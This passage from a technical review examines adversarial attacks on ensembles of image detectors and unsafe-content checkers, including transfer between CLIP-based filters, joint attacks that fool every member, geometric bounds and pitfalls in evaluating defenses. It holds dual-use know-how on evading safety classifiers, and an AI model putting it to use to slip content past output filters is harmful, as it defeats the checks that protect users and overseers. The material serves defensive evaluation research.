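Other experiments show that sharing a backbone or training data does not reliably predict transfer. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, trained four convolutional and four CLIP-based detectors on one dataset. At the lower of two main attack strengths, attacks transferred between the two families with success rates below 46%. Among the convolutional detectors, altered images transferred well between two ResNet-50 networks and a ConvNeXt network that all keep full resolution in their first layer. They did not transfer well from these three to another ResNet-50, which shrinks the image in that layer. One of the full-resolution ResNet-50s differed from it only in this respect, so the first-layer design mattered more than having the same backbone.

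Even this finding does not always hold. Co23 and W20 differ in the same way, and also in how their developers varied the training images, yet in *RAID* each was extremely vulnerable to images altered to fool the other. The two studies used different data, attacks and measures, any of which could explain the conflict, so an operator would have to test the actual pair of detectors.

De Rosa and colleagues also found that when images altered to fool one family were tested on the other, convolutional detectors were prone to accept altered generated images as real. CLIP-based detectors tended instead to mistake altered real images for generated ones, and only when the alterations were strong. A measure that combines both errors, such as the one in *RAID*, can therefore understate the risk that a convolutional second member will let a generated image through.

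*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) tested four of the same designs as *RAID*, all trained on one set of images, with an attack budget of 8/255. The two CLIP-based detectors were again highly vulnerable to images made against each other. Images made against one of them lowered the other's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.18, while images made against the convolutional detectors left it at about 0.8. However, images made against the CLIP version of one training method, DRCT, also lowered the AUROC of the ConvNeXt version from 0.86 to 0.16, despite their different backbones. Images made against the other CLIP-based detector lowered it only to 0.59. The shared training method may explain this difference, but images made against the ConvNeXt version did not have the same effect on the CLIP version. In *RAID*, which includes the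 same two designs as Ch24C and Ch24CN, images made against K24 affected the ConvNeXt version slightly more than images made against the CLIP version did.

The strongest evidence that different designs don't block transfer comes from deepfake detection. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors from scratch on the same videos of faces. Some rely mainly on visible detail and others on frequency patterns, the fine regularities that manipulation leaves in an image. With the strongest of three attacks, images made against one detector fooled another 89.8% of the time on average, at a budget of 9/255. The other two attacks succeeded 56.5% and 59.9% of the time.

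The shared training data may have contributed, but Serrano and colleagues did not vary it; their tests across datasets changed only the images under attack. In the experiment by Mamede and colleagues, images altered to fool one detector fooled others trained on the same images only 21% to 37% of the time under the more transferable attack, so shared data alone probably does not explain a transfer rate near 90%.

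Detectors that work on the same principle can also share a weakness. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) studied three such detectors in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. Each detector passes an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and judges the image by how much it changes. Altered images transferred between the three, which the researchers attribute to the detectors' shared principle.

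### Evidence from unsafe-image checkers

For checkers of unsafe content, the closest equivalent to the *RAID* table measures the opposite error, in which harmless images are flagged as unsafe. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images to cause this error in four vision-language judges, Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. With full access to a judge and a perturbation budget of 16/255, they fooled that judge 75.6% to 85.9% of the time. The same images fooled the other three judges only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the judges' different vision encoders, which fits the results from the other tasks.

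A determined attacker would probably achieve higher transfer than these figures show. Shi and colleagues considered a company that wants to disrupt a rival's service without harming its own, so low transfer suited their purpose and they did not try to increase it. Low transfer also does not protect an ensemble from this attack under the any-flag rule, because each added detector gives the attacker another target.

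No comparable table appears to have been published for unsafe images altered to look safe. *Mirage* (2026) reports evading three checkers of different design separately, but it did not test them as an ensemble, so its results don't show how often one image would have evaded all three. A useful test would start with unsafe images that every checker catches, alter them to evade one checker at a time, and measure the share that each of the others then misses at a fixed false-positive rate. This starting set would keep gaps in coverage, such as Q16's failure to detect nudity, from being mistaken for transfer.

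Until someone publishes such a table, the results for other tasks are only a rough guide. Detectors of AI-generated images rely on faint, easily disturbed traces, which may differ between detectors. Unsafe content, by contrast, is usually visible to any good encoder. That could make a single checker harder to fool, but it could also mean that an alteration that hides the content from one encoder hides it from others.

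Transfer is easiest to predict between checkers that share an unchanged copy of CLIP. Musso and colleagues' attacker needed only the backbone, and the three CLIP-based detectors in *RAID* were all highly vulnerable to images made against one another. Combining the Stable Diffusion filter, MultiHeaded and LAION's detector would therefore probably add little protection against an attacker who knows one of them, at least where the versions of CLIP match. Adding the older NudeNet classifier is more promising, but it does worse on unaltered sexual images, so it would miss some of the pictures made to fool a CLIP-based checker even if the alterations had no effect on it.

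## Why diversity hinders transfer more than a joint attack

In the *RAID* tests, images altered to fool a CLIP-based detector hardly affected two of the convolutional detectors, but images altered to fool six detectors at once greatly weakened the seventh. A simple geometric example shows how a set of different detectors can protect well against an attack on one of them but poorly against an attack on all of them.

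### An example with two checkers

A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each brightness value, so altering the picture moves the point. The gradient of a detector's score is the direction in which a small move raises the score fastest, and a move in the opposite direction lowers it fastest. A small move of a given length changes the score in proportion to the cosine of its angle to the gradient, so a perpendicular move has no effect.

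As a simplified illustration, imagine two linear output checkers, meaning that each one's gradient is the same for every image. Real checkers are not linear. Let d₁ and d₂ be the unit vectors along which the two scores fall fastest, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Both checkers score an unsafe picture γ above their thresholds, and moving the picture a distance of 1 along d₁ or d₂ lowers the corresponding checker's score by 1.

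If the attacker knows only the first checker, the best move is along d₁. A move of length t lowers the first score by t but the second by only ct, so the move must have length γ to fool the first checker and γ/c to fool the second.

In a joint attack, a move r has to lower both scores by at least γ, so r·d₁ ≥ γ and r·d₂ ≥ γ. Adding these conditions gives r·(d₁ + d₂) ≥ 2γ. The left side cannot exceed the length of r times the length of d₁ + d₂, which is √(2 + 2c). The length of r must therefore be at least

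2γ / √(2 + 2c) = γ√(2/(1 + c)),

and a move halfway between d₁ and d₂ fools both checkers at exactly this length.

| Cosine c between the gradients | Change aimed only at the first checker fools both at | Smallest change that fools both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ | γ |
| 0.8 | 1.25γ | 1.05γ |
| 0.5 | 2γ | 1.15γ |
| 0.2 | 5γ | 1.29γ |
| 0 | Never | 1.41γ |

At a cosine of 0.2, an attacker who knows only one checker needs a change five times as large to fool both as to fool that one alone. If the attacker knows both checkers, the change only has to be 29% larger.

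Adding checkers only slowly increases the change needed to fool them all. If n checkers have perpendicular gradients, the move γ(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) lowers every score by γ, and by Pythagoras' theorem its length is γ√n. No shorter move works, because the attacker must cover a distance of γ in each of n perpendicular directions. Four checkers therefore only double the change needed for one, and it takes sixteen to double it again. If every pair of gradients instead has a cosine of 0.2, the joint attack never needs a move longer than 2.24γ, however many checkers the operator adds.

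These lengths measure the change as a whole, but a budget such as 8/255 limits each brightness value separately, which can favor the joint attacker even more. If two checkers respond to entirely different pixels, their gradients are perpendicular, but the attacker can alter both sets of pixels at once without exceeding the limit on any of them, so the second checker doesn't increase the budget the attacker needs.

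### What changes with real detectors

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) derives the same relationship for classifiers in general. When the loss is approximately linear, a change aimed at a surrogate has only a fraction of the effect on the target that a change aimed directly at it would have. That fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The linear approximation is good for very small changes, or for classifiers whose gradients vary little between nearby inputs. The gradients of most neural networks vary a lot, so the gradient at the original picture poorly predicts the effect of larger changes.

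*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), an early study of object recognition, reports that five networks trained on ImageNet photographs had nearly perpendicular gradients. If the networks were linear, a change aimed at one would therefore not fool another. Very small changes did transfer poorly, but after larger changes, with a typical size of about 23 brightness steps, the other networks judged only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. A map of the networks' decisions around one picture showed that each network was right only in a small central region. A large enough change could leave all of these regions, whatever the gradients were at the center.

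The joint attack worked better and made smaller changes. Images made against four of the networks had a typical change of about 17 steps, and the fifth network, not used in the attack, classified at most 6% of them correctly.

Transfer is also easier because an attacker has many ways to fool the same detector. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted the perpendicular directions in which a change of length ε raises a classifier's loss by at least γ, here the increase needed to cause an error. Under the straight-line approximation, the number is at most

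ε²‖g‖²/γ²,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. To see why, note that the gradient must have a component of at least γ/ε along each of these directions. The squares of its components along perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than ‖g‖², so k directions require k(γ/ε)² ≤ ‖g‖². With a gradient of length 1 and a budget of 5γ, up to 25 independent directions fool the detector, and doubling the budget quadruples the number. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the count to budgets that limit each pixel, and Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022), in *D4*, extend it to detectors with separate inputs.

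Tramèr and colleagues then looked for such directions in networks that read handwritten digits. For one pair of simple networks, they found an average of 44 directions that fooled the first, and 25 of these also fooled the second. For a pair of convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2. They also measured how far a picture had to move in the direction of an attack before a network made an error. This distance averaged 1.64 for one network, and a second network's boundary lay only 0.32 away from the first one's. An attacker who moved the picture slightly further than needed to fool the first network would therefore often fool the second.

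Such closeness is not inevitable. The researchers also built a version of the digit task in which altered images did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

### Shared fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the similar boundaries of separately trained networks to patterns in the data. In the paper, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation survives any change within the perturbation budget, and non-robust if a small change can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both kinds, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Two networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses those features fools both networks.

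Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features are informative by building a training set that looked entirely mislabeled. They altered each picture slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then used that class as its label. A picture of a dog might look unchanged but carry the label "cat." In one version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A new network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could have learned to do this only from the fragile patterns that the alterations added.

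The researchers also trained five different architectures on such a set, made with ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by images made against ResNet-50. Five architectures are too few to establish a general law, but the result is what one would expect if shared fragile features cause transfer. It also suggests why changing only the architecture gives limited protection, since the new network can still learn the same patterns from the data.

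Avoiding these features may be difficult. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, any two good detectors may share some features. Training for robustness does not remove this overlap. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that altered images could transfer poorly between a robust and an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, yet transfer better between robust classifiers with different architectures. It found the same problem in purifiers, which try to remove alterations before a classifier sees the image. With the same classifier throughout and alterations limited to 4/255, images made against one purifier got past others 80.4% of the time on average.

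### Dissimilar gradients are not enough

An operator could try to train the members to have different gradients. This can reduce transfer, as *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But *TRS* (2021) proves that dissimilar gradients guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the image changes. Without smoothness, two models can have jagged decision boundaries that run very close together even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

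The theorem concerns an attacker who wants both models to give an altered image a particular wrong label. If the models classify the original correctly, the probability that both then give the wrong label is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²),

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model gives for the wrong label before the attack. B is the greatest length of either gradient, and S is the highest cosine between the two gradients for any image. The last term allows for curvature: β is the fastest rate at which either gradient can change, so a less smooth model has a larger β and a weaker guarantee.

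The square root also appears in the two-checker example, where a move halfway between the gradients has √((1 + c)/2) of its full effect on each checker. In the theorem, a change that has its full effect on one model has at most this fraction of its full effect on the other. Going from identical to perpendicular gradients therefore reduces the middle term only from 2εB to 1.71εB. The bound covers any change that fools both models, including one from a joint attack, so the theorem gives no reason to expect perpendicular gradients to help much more than they do in the simple example.

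*TRS* tested ensembles against attackers with full access to every member, again on CIFAR-10. An ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a one-step attack with a budget of 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps, but 0.0% against a 50-step attack with half that budget. Training for smoothness as well raised accuracy against the 50-step attack to 50.5%, though it fell to 15.1% when the budget doubled. Smoothness also makes each member harder to fool alone, so greater diversity does not explain the whole improvement.

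Gradients that point in opposing directions would hinder a joint attack more than perpendicular ones. In the two-checker example, a cosine of −0.8 raises the size of the change needed to fool both checkers to 3.16γ. But a change that lowered one checker's detection score would then raise the other's, which is hard to reconcile with both recognizing the same content. *TRS* trains for perpendicular gradients, based on the expectation that opposed ones would produce contradictory models.

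### Whether strong models become alike

If good encoders come to represent images the same way, operators will find it harder to assemble a varied ensemble. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They compared 78 vision models by measuring how much an image's nearest neighbors in one model's embedding space overlapped with its nearest neighbors in another's. Models that performed well on more tasks had more similar embeddings.

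Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models' representations converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions. The similarity between vision and language models also rose with ability, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They also note that models built for a special purpose might not converge, which could apply to a checker trained only to find nudity.

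Later papers disagree about how much models converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their embeddings are unrelated. After they corrected for this in pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbors.

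Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the overall trend, so whether the whole structure converges remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that both the agreement and its growth with model size weaken when the test requires similarities to match more closely. Some of the measured similarity may also come from architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers only language models, untrained networks had a higher similarity score (0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

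Even a settled answer would not tell an operator which checkers to combine, because similar embeddings and shared weaknesses are different things. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this with a classifier that multiplies an embedding φ(x) by a set of weights w. If a second classifier transforms the embedding by an invertible matrix Q⁻¹ and the weights by Qᵀ, its score is

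(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x).

Two classifiers can have very different embeddings, with different nearest neighbors for the same image, even if every altered image that fools one also fools the other. Two encoders can also agree on which ordinary photographs are alike but respond differently to a tiny, deliberate change. For example, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that encoders give weight to different regions of the same image, which weakens transfer between them.

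Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found no consistent correlation between embedding similarity and transfer among 20 convolutional networks for object recognition. A trained predictor did well for some attacks, but those attacks transferred at nearly the same rate to most networks, which made prediction easy. The similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, so the study could have missed a relationship that appears among more varied models.

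An operator therefore cannot choose checkers by comparing their embeddings alone. If strong encoders do converge in ways that align their gradients, the ensemble will mainly lose protection against transfer. In the two-checker example, raising the cosine from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the change needed for transfer from 5γ to 1.25γ. The change needed for a joint attack falls only from 1.29γ to 1.05γ, because even the lower cosine gave little protection against it.

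## Ensembles tested against attackers who target every member

In the two-checker example, an attacker who knows both checkers can fool both with a change only slightly larger than fooling one requires. Real networks are not linear, so only experiments can show whether fooling several of them at once also takes so little extra change. Researchers have run such experiments since 2017, but nearly all have tested networks that recognize objects or digits, or detectors of adversarial images, rather than output checkers.

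### Three combined defenses

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defenses together make a strong one. Their adaptive attacker had white-box access to every network and to the rule that combined them. For each test, they sampled 100 images from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, or from CIFAR-10, and kept those that the classifier recognized correctly. Each attack used a single objective covering all parts of the defense to get past the whole defense with as small a change to the image as possible.

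The first defense, feature squeezing, detects adversarial images by running one classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer color levels and a smoothed copy. If the outputs differ too much, it rejects the picture. The two treatments should complement each other, because reducing the color levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few.

The second defense is an ensemble of networks that read digits. One network covers all ten digits, and up to 20 specialists each cover a subset, chosen based on which digits networks tend to confuse in adversarial images. The system is fully confident only when the general network and every specialist that covers a digit agree on that digit.

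The third ensemble combines three detectors of adversarial images under the any-flag rule, which makes it the most similar of the three ensembles to a set of output checkers. Different groups designed these detectors without intending them to work together. One is a separate network that examines the image, another examines the classifier's inner layers, and the last checks whether the values in the classifier's final hidden layer look typical.

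The attack got past all three defenses and succeeded on every image against the first two. Distortion is therefore more informative than the success rate. The table gives the average distortion, measured as the length of the change to an image, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Defense | Images | No defense | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
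| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On MNIST, combining the two treatments raised the distortion by 23% over color reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination seems weaker than color reduction alone, but this is probably an artifact of the search. A picture that passes the combined test gets nearly the same answer with and without color reduction, so it should usually beat color reduction alone as well. The figures are the smallest changes the attack found, and smaller ones may exist. The smallest change is hard to find because color reduction gives an attack no gradient to follow.

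Fooling the specialists required 81.2% more distortion than fooling a single classifier of digits. Part of this increase may come from a harder goal, since the attacker had to make the ensemble agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit, while the figure for the single classifier seems to allow any wrong digit. When the chosen digit was one that adversarial images of the original are often mistaken for, the average distortion was only 1.86.

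Adding the three detectors raised the distortion needed by about 60%. That is less than the doubling that the √n formula gives for four equally hard members (here the classifier and its three detectors) with perpendicular gradients. The 60% increase also overstates the benefit of combining detectors, because it is measured against a classifier with no detector. He and colleagues report that the combination needed hardly more distortion than the strongest detector alone.

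They describe all these changes as small, which is true for the CIFAR-10 pictures, where 0.18 spread evenly over 3,072 values is less than one brightness step per value. On MNIST, 4.76 spread evenly over a digit's 784 values would be about 43 of the 255 steps per value, which is easily visible.

### Transfer between the three detectors

To explain why the detectors added so little, He and colleagues made images to fool each one separately and tested them on the other two. The table lists each detector by its lead designer's name and shows how often the images fooled it.

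| Images made against | Gong (separate network) | Metzen (inner layers) | Feinman (last hidden layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

He and colleagues conclude that transfer makes the attacker's task easier, since images that fool one detector often fool the others. The table supports this for Feinman's detector, which almost never caught images made against either of the others and so added little to them. But images made against Feinman's detector rarely fooled the other two. An operator already running Feinman's detector would have gained a lot by adding one of the others, if the attacker did not know about the addition.

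Transfer cannot fully explain why the joint attack succeeded. At most 51% of the images made against Metzen's detector could have gotten past all three, because only 51% also fooled Gong's. For images made against the other two detectors, the limits are 43% and 18%. The any-flag rule would therefore have stopped at least 49% of the images made against any single detector, yet the joint attack got past all three with little extra distortion.

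The experiment also favored the attacker in several ways. Earlier work had found that each detector alone only slightly increased the change an attacker had to make to an image. Feature squeezing and the set of detectors each relied on one shared classifier, so their parts were less varied than they might appear. The specialists were separate networks, but they were trained on the same collection of digits. The images were tiny, and the attacker had full knowledge of the defense.

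Given these limitations, the results show that combining defenses usually made attacks harder but still feasible. He and colleagues measured how large a change the attacker needed, not how often attacks succeeded within a fixed limit, so their figures don't give an ensemble's miss rate when changes are limited to, for example, 8/255.

### Ensembles trained to be diverse

Later designers trained the members to differ from one another. Pang and colleagues (2019) trained several networks together and rewarded them for differing in the scores they gave the wrong classes, while each still had to recognize the right one. This should make it harder for an attacker to push all the members toward the same mistake. On CIFAR-10, they reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% against an attack budget of 0.01, about 2.5 brightness steps.

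Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced this to 0%. They found no sign of gradient masking. The original attack had stopped too early, and running it until it stopped improving reduced the figure to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack removed the rest. Pang and colleagues had used many attacks, but three of the main ones were so similar that the failure of all three was little more evidence of robustness than the failure of one.

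Two other ensembles among the thirteen defenses in that study did little better:

- One used error-correcting codes. Each member learned a different way of splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and the members' answers together spelled out a code for the class, with enough redundancy to tolerate some errors. Its robust accuracy fell from a reported 57% to under 5% at a budget of about 8/255.
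- The other took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. At the same budget, its robust accuracy fell to 1.5%.

A fourth design, which used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class, kept some of its robustness. At a false-positive rate of 5% and a perturbation budget of 8/255, better attacks reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. An ordinary adversarially trained classifier is more robust than either version, so the design's gain over undefended networks is not evidence that using several detectors helped.

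*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) found that the problem was common among ensembles trained for diversity. When the members' gradients point in different directions, they can largely cancel in the sum, so an attack that follows the sum makes little progress and the ensemble looks robust. An attack that adjusted the weight given to each member cut the accuracy of most of the ensembles to 0% or nearly 0% on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.02 (about 5 brightness steps). It worked whether the ensemble averaged probabilities, added raw scores or took a vote.

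Yu and colleagues showed that an ensemble that adds its members' scores can be wrong even when most members are right, because a few confident mistakes outweigh the others. A robust accuracy of 0% for such an ensemble therefore does not mean that one image can fool every member, which is what an attacker must do under the any-flag rule. The tests that He and colleagues ran on the specialists and the three detectors are closer to that case, because the attacker had to fool all the relevant networks, but those networks were weak.

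#### Independent members

Christian Gagné, one of the designers of the ensemble of specialists, later worked on a new version of the error-correcting design. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) suspected that the earlier version had failed partly because its members shared layers. They compared 16-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, using attacks adapted from Tramèr and colleagues' study. The table gives each ensemble's accuracy under the strongest attack within this budget.

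| Ensemble of 16 members | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, averaged | 90.9% | About 0% |
| Error-correcting code, four members per shared feature extractor | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| Error-correcting code, two members per shared feature extractor | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| Error-correcting code, independent members | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| Independent members with adversarial training | 80.7% | 41.6% |

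Averaging 16 separately trained networks gave almost no protection. Giving an ensemble's members different tasks helped considerably, but only when they did not share the layers that extract features from the image. Many output checkers share CLIP as their feature extractor, which is another reason to expect little protection from combining them.

The 26.4% may be harder for output checkers to match, because each member of this ensemble learned a different division of the classes, whereas output checkers for the same kind of content all make much the same distinction. But the attacker needed to fool only four of the 16 members, and the any-flag rule would require fooling all of them. Independent ensembles of 32 and 64 members were slightly less robust than the ensemble of 16, possibly because the longer codes gave the members more similar tasks.

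### Many weak defenses

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, accept that small sets of weak defenses fail but argue that large, varied ones can work. Each member of their ensembles is a classifier trained on pictures altered in a different way, such as by rotation, compression or noise removal. They built 72 members for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, which has pictures like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The members of each main ensemble still share an architecture and learn from versions of the same pictures.

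The ensembles usually made fewer errors than an adversarially trained classifier when the attacker did not know about the defense. In a transfer test, the attacker trained a surrogate model on the ensemble's outputs and made images to fool the surrogate. Those images fooled the ensemble about a quarter less often than images made the same way fooled an undefended classifier.

Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to a majority vote of the 22 members. They limited the length of the change as a fraction of the picture's length, treating both as vectors of brightness values. At a limit of 0.05, 7.4% of the altered images fooled the vote, and the typical image fooled only one member. At 0.275, 71.8% succeeded, and these fooled 18 members on average. The usual change of 8/255, applied to every value of a mid-gray picture, has a relative length of about 0.06, so the ensemble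 resisted changes of roughly the usual size but failed under much larger ones.

But the low figure came from a weak attack, which altered the picture for one member at a time with a method that takes only one step along the gradient. That figure does not show how well the ensemble would resist a strong joint attack within the same limit. Meng and colleagues also ran a second attack that optimized over all known members together. This attack succeeded more often as the attacker gained access to more members, without needing larger changes.

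They give two reasons why their attacker would still struggle. The first is that the strongest images took 34 seconds each to make, 170 times as long as images made against the undefended classifier. That might discourage someone who needs millions of images, but not someone who wants to get a few past a filter. The second is that the altered images are easy to detect. On MNIST, an adapted version of Feinman's detector, which He and colleagues had already fooled in 2017, caught 89.8% of those made by a white-box attacker. But this detector was added after the attack had finished, so the test measured only whether images made without targeting it would also fool it.

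*CARE* (2024) tested ensembles on computer security tasks and found similar results. An adaptive attack easily defeated a simple ensemble, while an ensemble with adversarial training resisted better.

### An ensemble within one network

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an ensemble from the layers of a single network. They found that when a network misclassifies an altered picture of a dog as a car, its intermediate layers often still represent a dog. Their defense gives the network several noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions, takes a prediction from each of many layers, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes a middle or lower-ranked score for each class instead of an average.

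Under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, the defense had a reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 result was better than that of the best existing defense. Attacks on the model also tended to produce changes that people could interpret, as attacks on truly robust models often do.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense from its public code and got 62% and 48% with the same standard attack. Adaptive attacks reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. The tests used only 100 images, so the results could be off by several points, but not by enough to support the original claims.

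The defense had weakened the standard attack by giving it poor gradients. Random noise made the loss jump with every tiny change to the picture, and the CrossMax rule made the gradients even worse. Images made against a simplified version that averaged the layers fooled the real defense more often than images made against the real defense directly, which should not happen if the rule makes the classifier truly harder to fool. This also casts doubt on the original paper's 17-fold gain in robust accuracy from combining ten separate networks with CrossMax, because that test used parts of the same standard attack.

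The first version of the re-evaluation reported that robust accuracy fell almost to zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack had exceeded its own limit on how much it could change an image. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its changes from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. The re-evaluators acknowledged the mistake, and the 11% and 14% come from their corrected version.

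Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defense. The two results are compatible because the models differ, and both are far below the 48% in the original paper. The layers of one network are a very limited kind of ensemble, so this failure is stronger evidence against trusting a standard attack than against combining detectors with different encoders.

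### More varied ensembles

Researchers have since designed joint attacks on much more varied sets of detectors, mainly ones that spot AI-generated images. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a single objective that covers 12 such detectors, with weights to account for some being harder to fool than others. The design shows that an attacker can still target detectors together when their architectures differ.

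Researchers often use attacks on every member of an ensemble to measure how well the adversarial images transfer to other detectors, rather than how often the ensemble itself misses them. For instance, Eddoubi and colleagues made images to attack all seven RAID detectors but tested them only on other detectors, so the results do not show how often a single image fooled all seven.

Keeping the members secret has another weakness in ensembles of the autoencoder-based detectors that Demchenko and colleagues studied. The most useful member is the autoencoder that helped make the picture, but someone who generated the picture on their own computer already has a copy of that autoencoder. If the operator leaves it out of the ensemble, the picture may pass the check without being altered first.

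Some designers now limit their claims to attackers who do not know the defense. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents SAFER, which helps an object classifier adjust to new kinds of pictures by combining its predictions on randomly altered copies of each one, with more weight on the more reliable predictions. Against an attack aimed directly at the defense, this weighting made almost no difference compared with a plain average. The paper claims robustness only to transferred images and calls the adaptive attacker an open challenge.

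### Checks for a sound test

A test of an ensemble has to attack the rule that the operator will use. Under the any-flag rule, an attack succeeds only if every member passes the image at its actual threshold, and progress in the attack's objective should always bring that outcome closer. The average of the members' losses does not guarantee this, because it can keep improving while one member still flags the image. Eddoubi and colleagues used this average for their joint attacks, and it produced misleading results in the early tests of random choice.

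The opposite mistake is to try to fool more detectors than the ensemble's rule requires. The designers' own attack on the class-by-class detectors tried to raise the score of every detector except the one for the correct class, although only the detector for the predicted class had to accept the image. The attack wasted its budget on the others, which is one reason Tramèr and colleagues could improve on it.

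One check for misleading gradients is to remove the limit on how much an attacker can change the image. An attacker who can alter every pixel by up to 255 brightness steps can replace the picture entirely, so robust accuracy should fall to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, found that one network still scored 16% under an attack with no effective limit, which meant the attack was failing for technical reasons. The first error-correcting ensemble had shown the same warning sign, with nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of half the brightness range, although its designers had taken the falling curve as evidence of real robustness. The version by Philippon and Gagné passed this check, with accuracy falling to about 0% by a budget of 0.08, or 20 brightness steps.

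Evaluators can also test the attack itself by modifying the defense so that every picture has an adversarial version nearby, then checking whether the attack finds it. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the attack from the original *Ensemble everything everywhere* evaluation, it succeeded only 60% of the time, which is too low for the attack to support a claim of robustness.

A good evaluation also strengthens the attack until more effort stops helping, by running it longer, repeating it from different starting points, averaging over any randomness in the defense, and trying different kinds of attack, including some that do not use gradients. Standard tools are a useful first step but are not enough. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack fooled the defense on only 52% of images, while the adaptive attack fooled it on more than 85%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace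 an attack designed for the specific defense.

The evaluator has to check the attack as carefully as the defense. After the error in their first version, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and used a separate program to measure the changes and run the original defense on the saved images. Such a program would also catch an image that passes only because the attack used a simplified copy of the ensemble or the wrong threshold.

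Someone should also look at the altered pictures. Fort found that some successful attacks within 8/255 changed what people saw. When a lecture audience had to choose from a short list of classes, most of them mistook an altered picture of a house for a road, as the model had. The pictures were very small, so a slight change could alter much of the visible content. In a test of output checkers, an attack should not count as successful if the altered picture no longer shows anything unsafe, even if every member passes the picture.

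## Detectors designed to rely on different information

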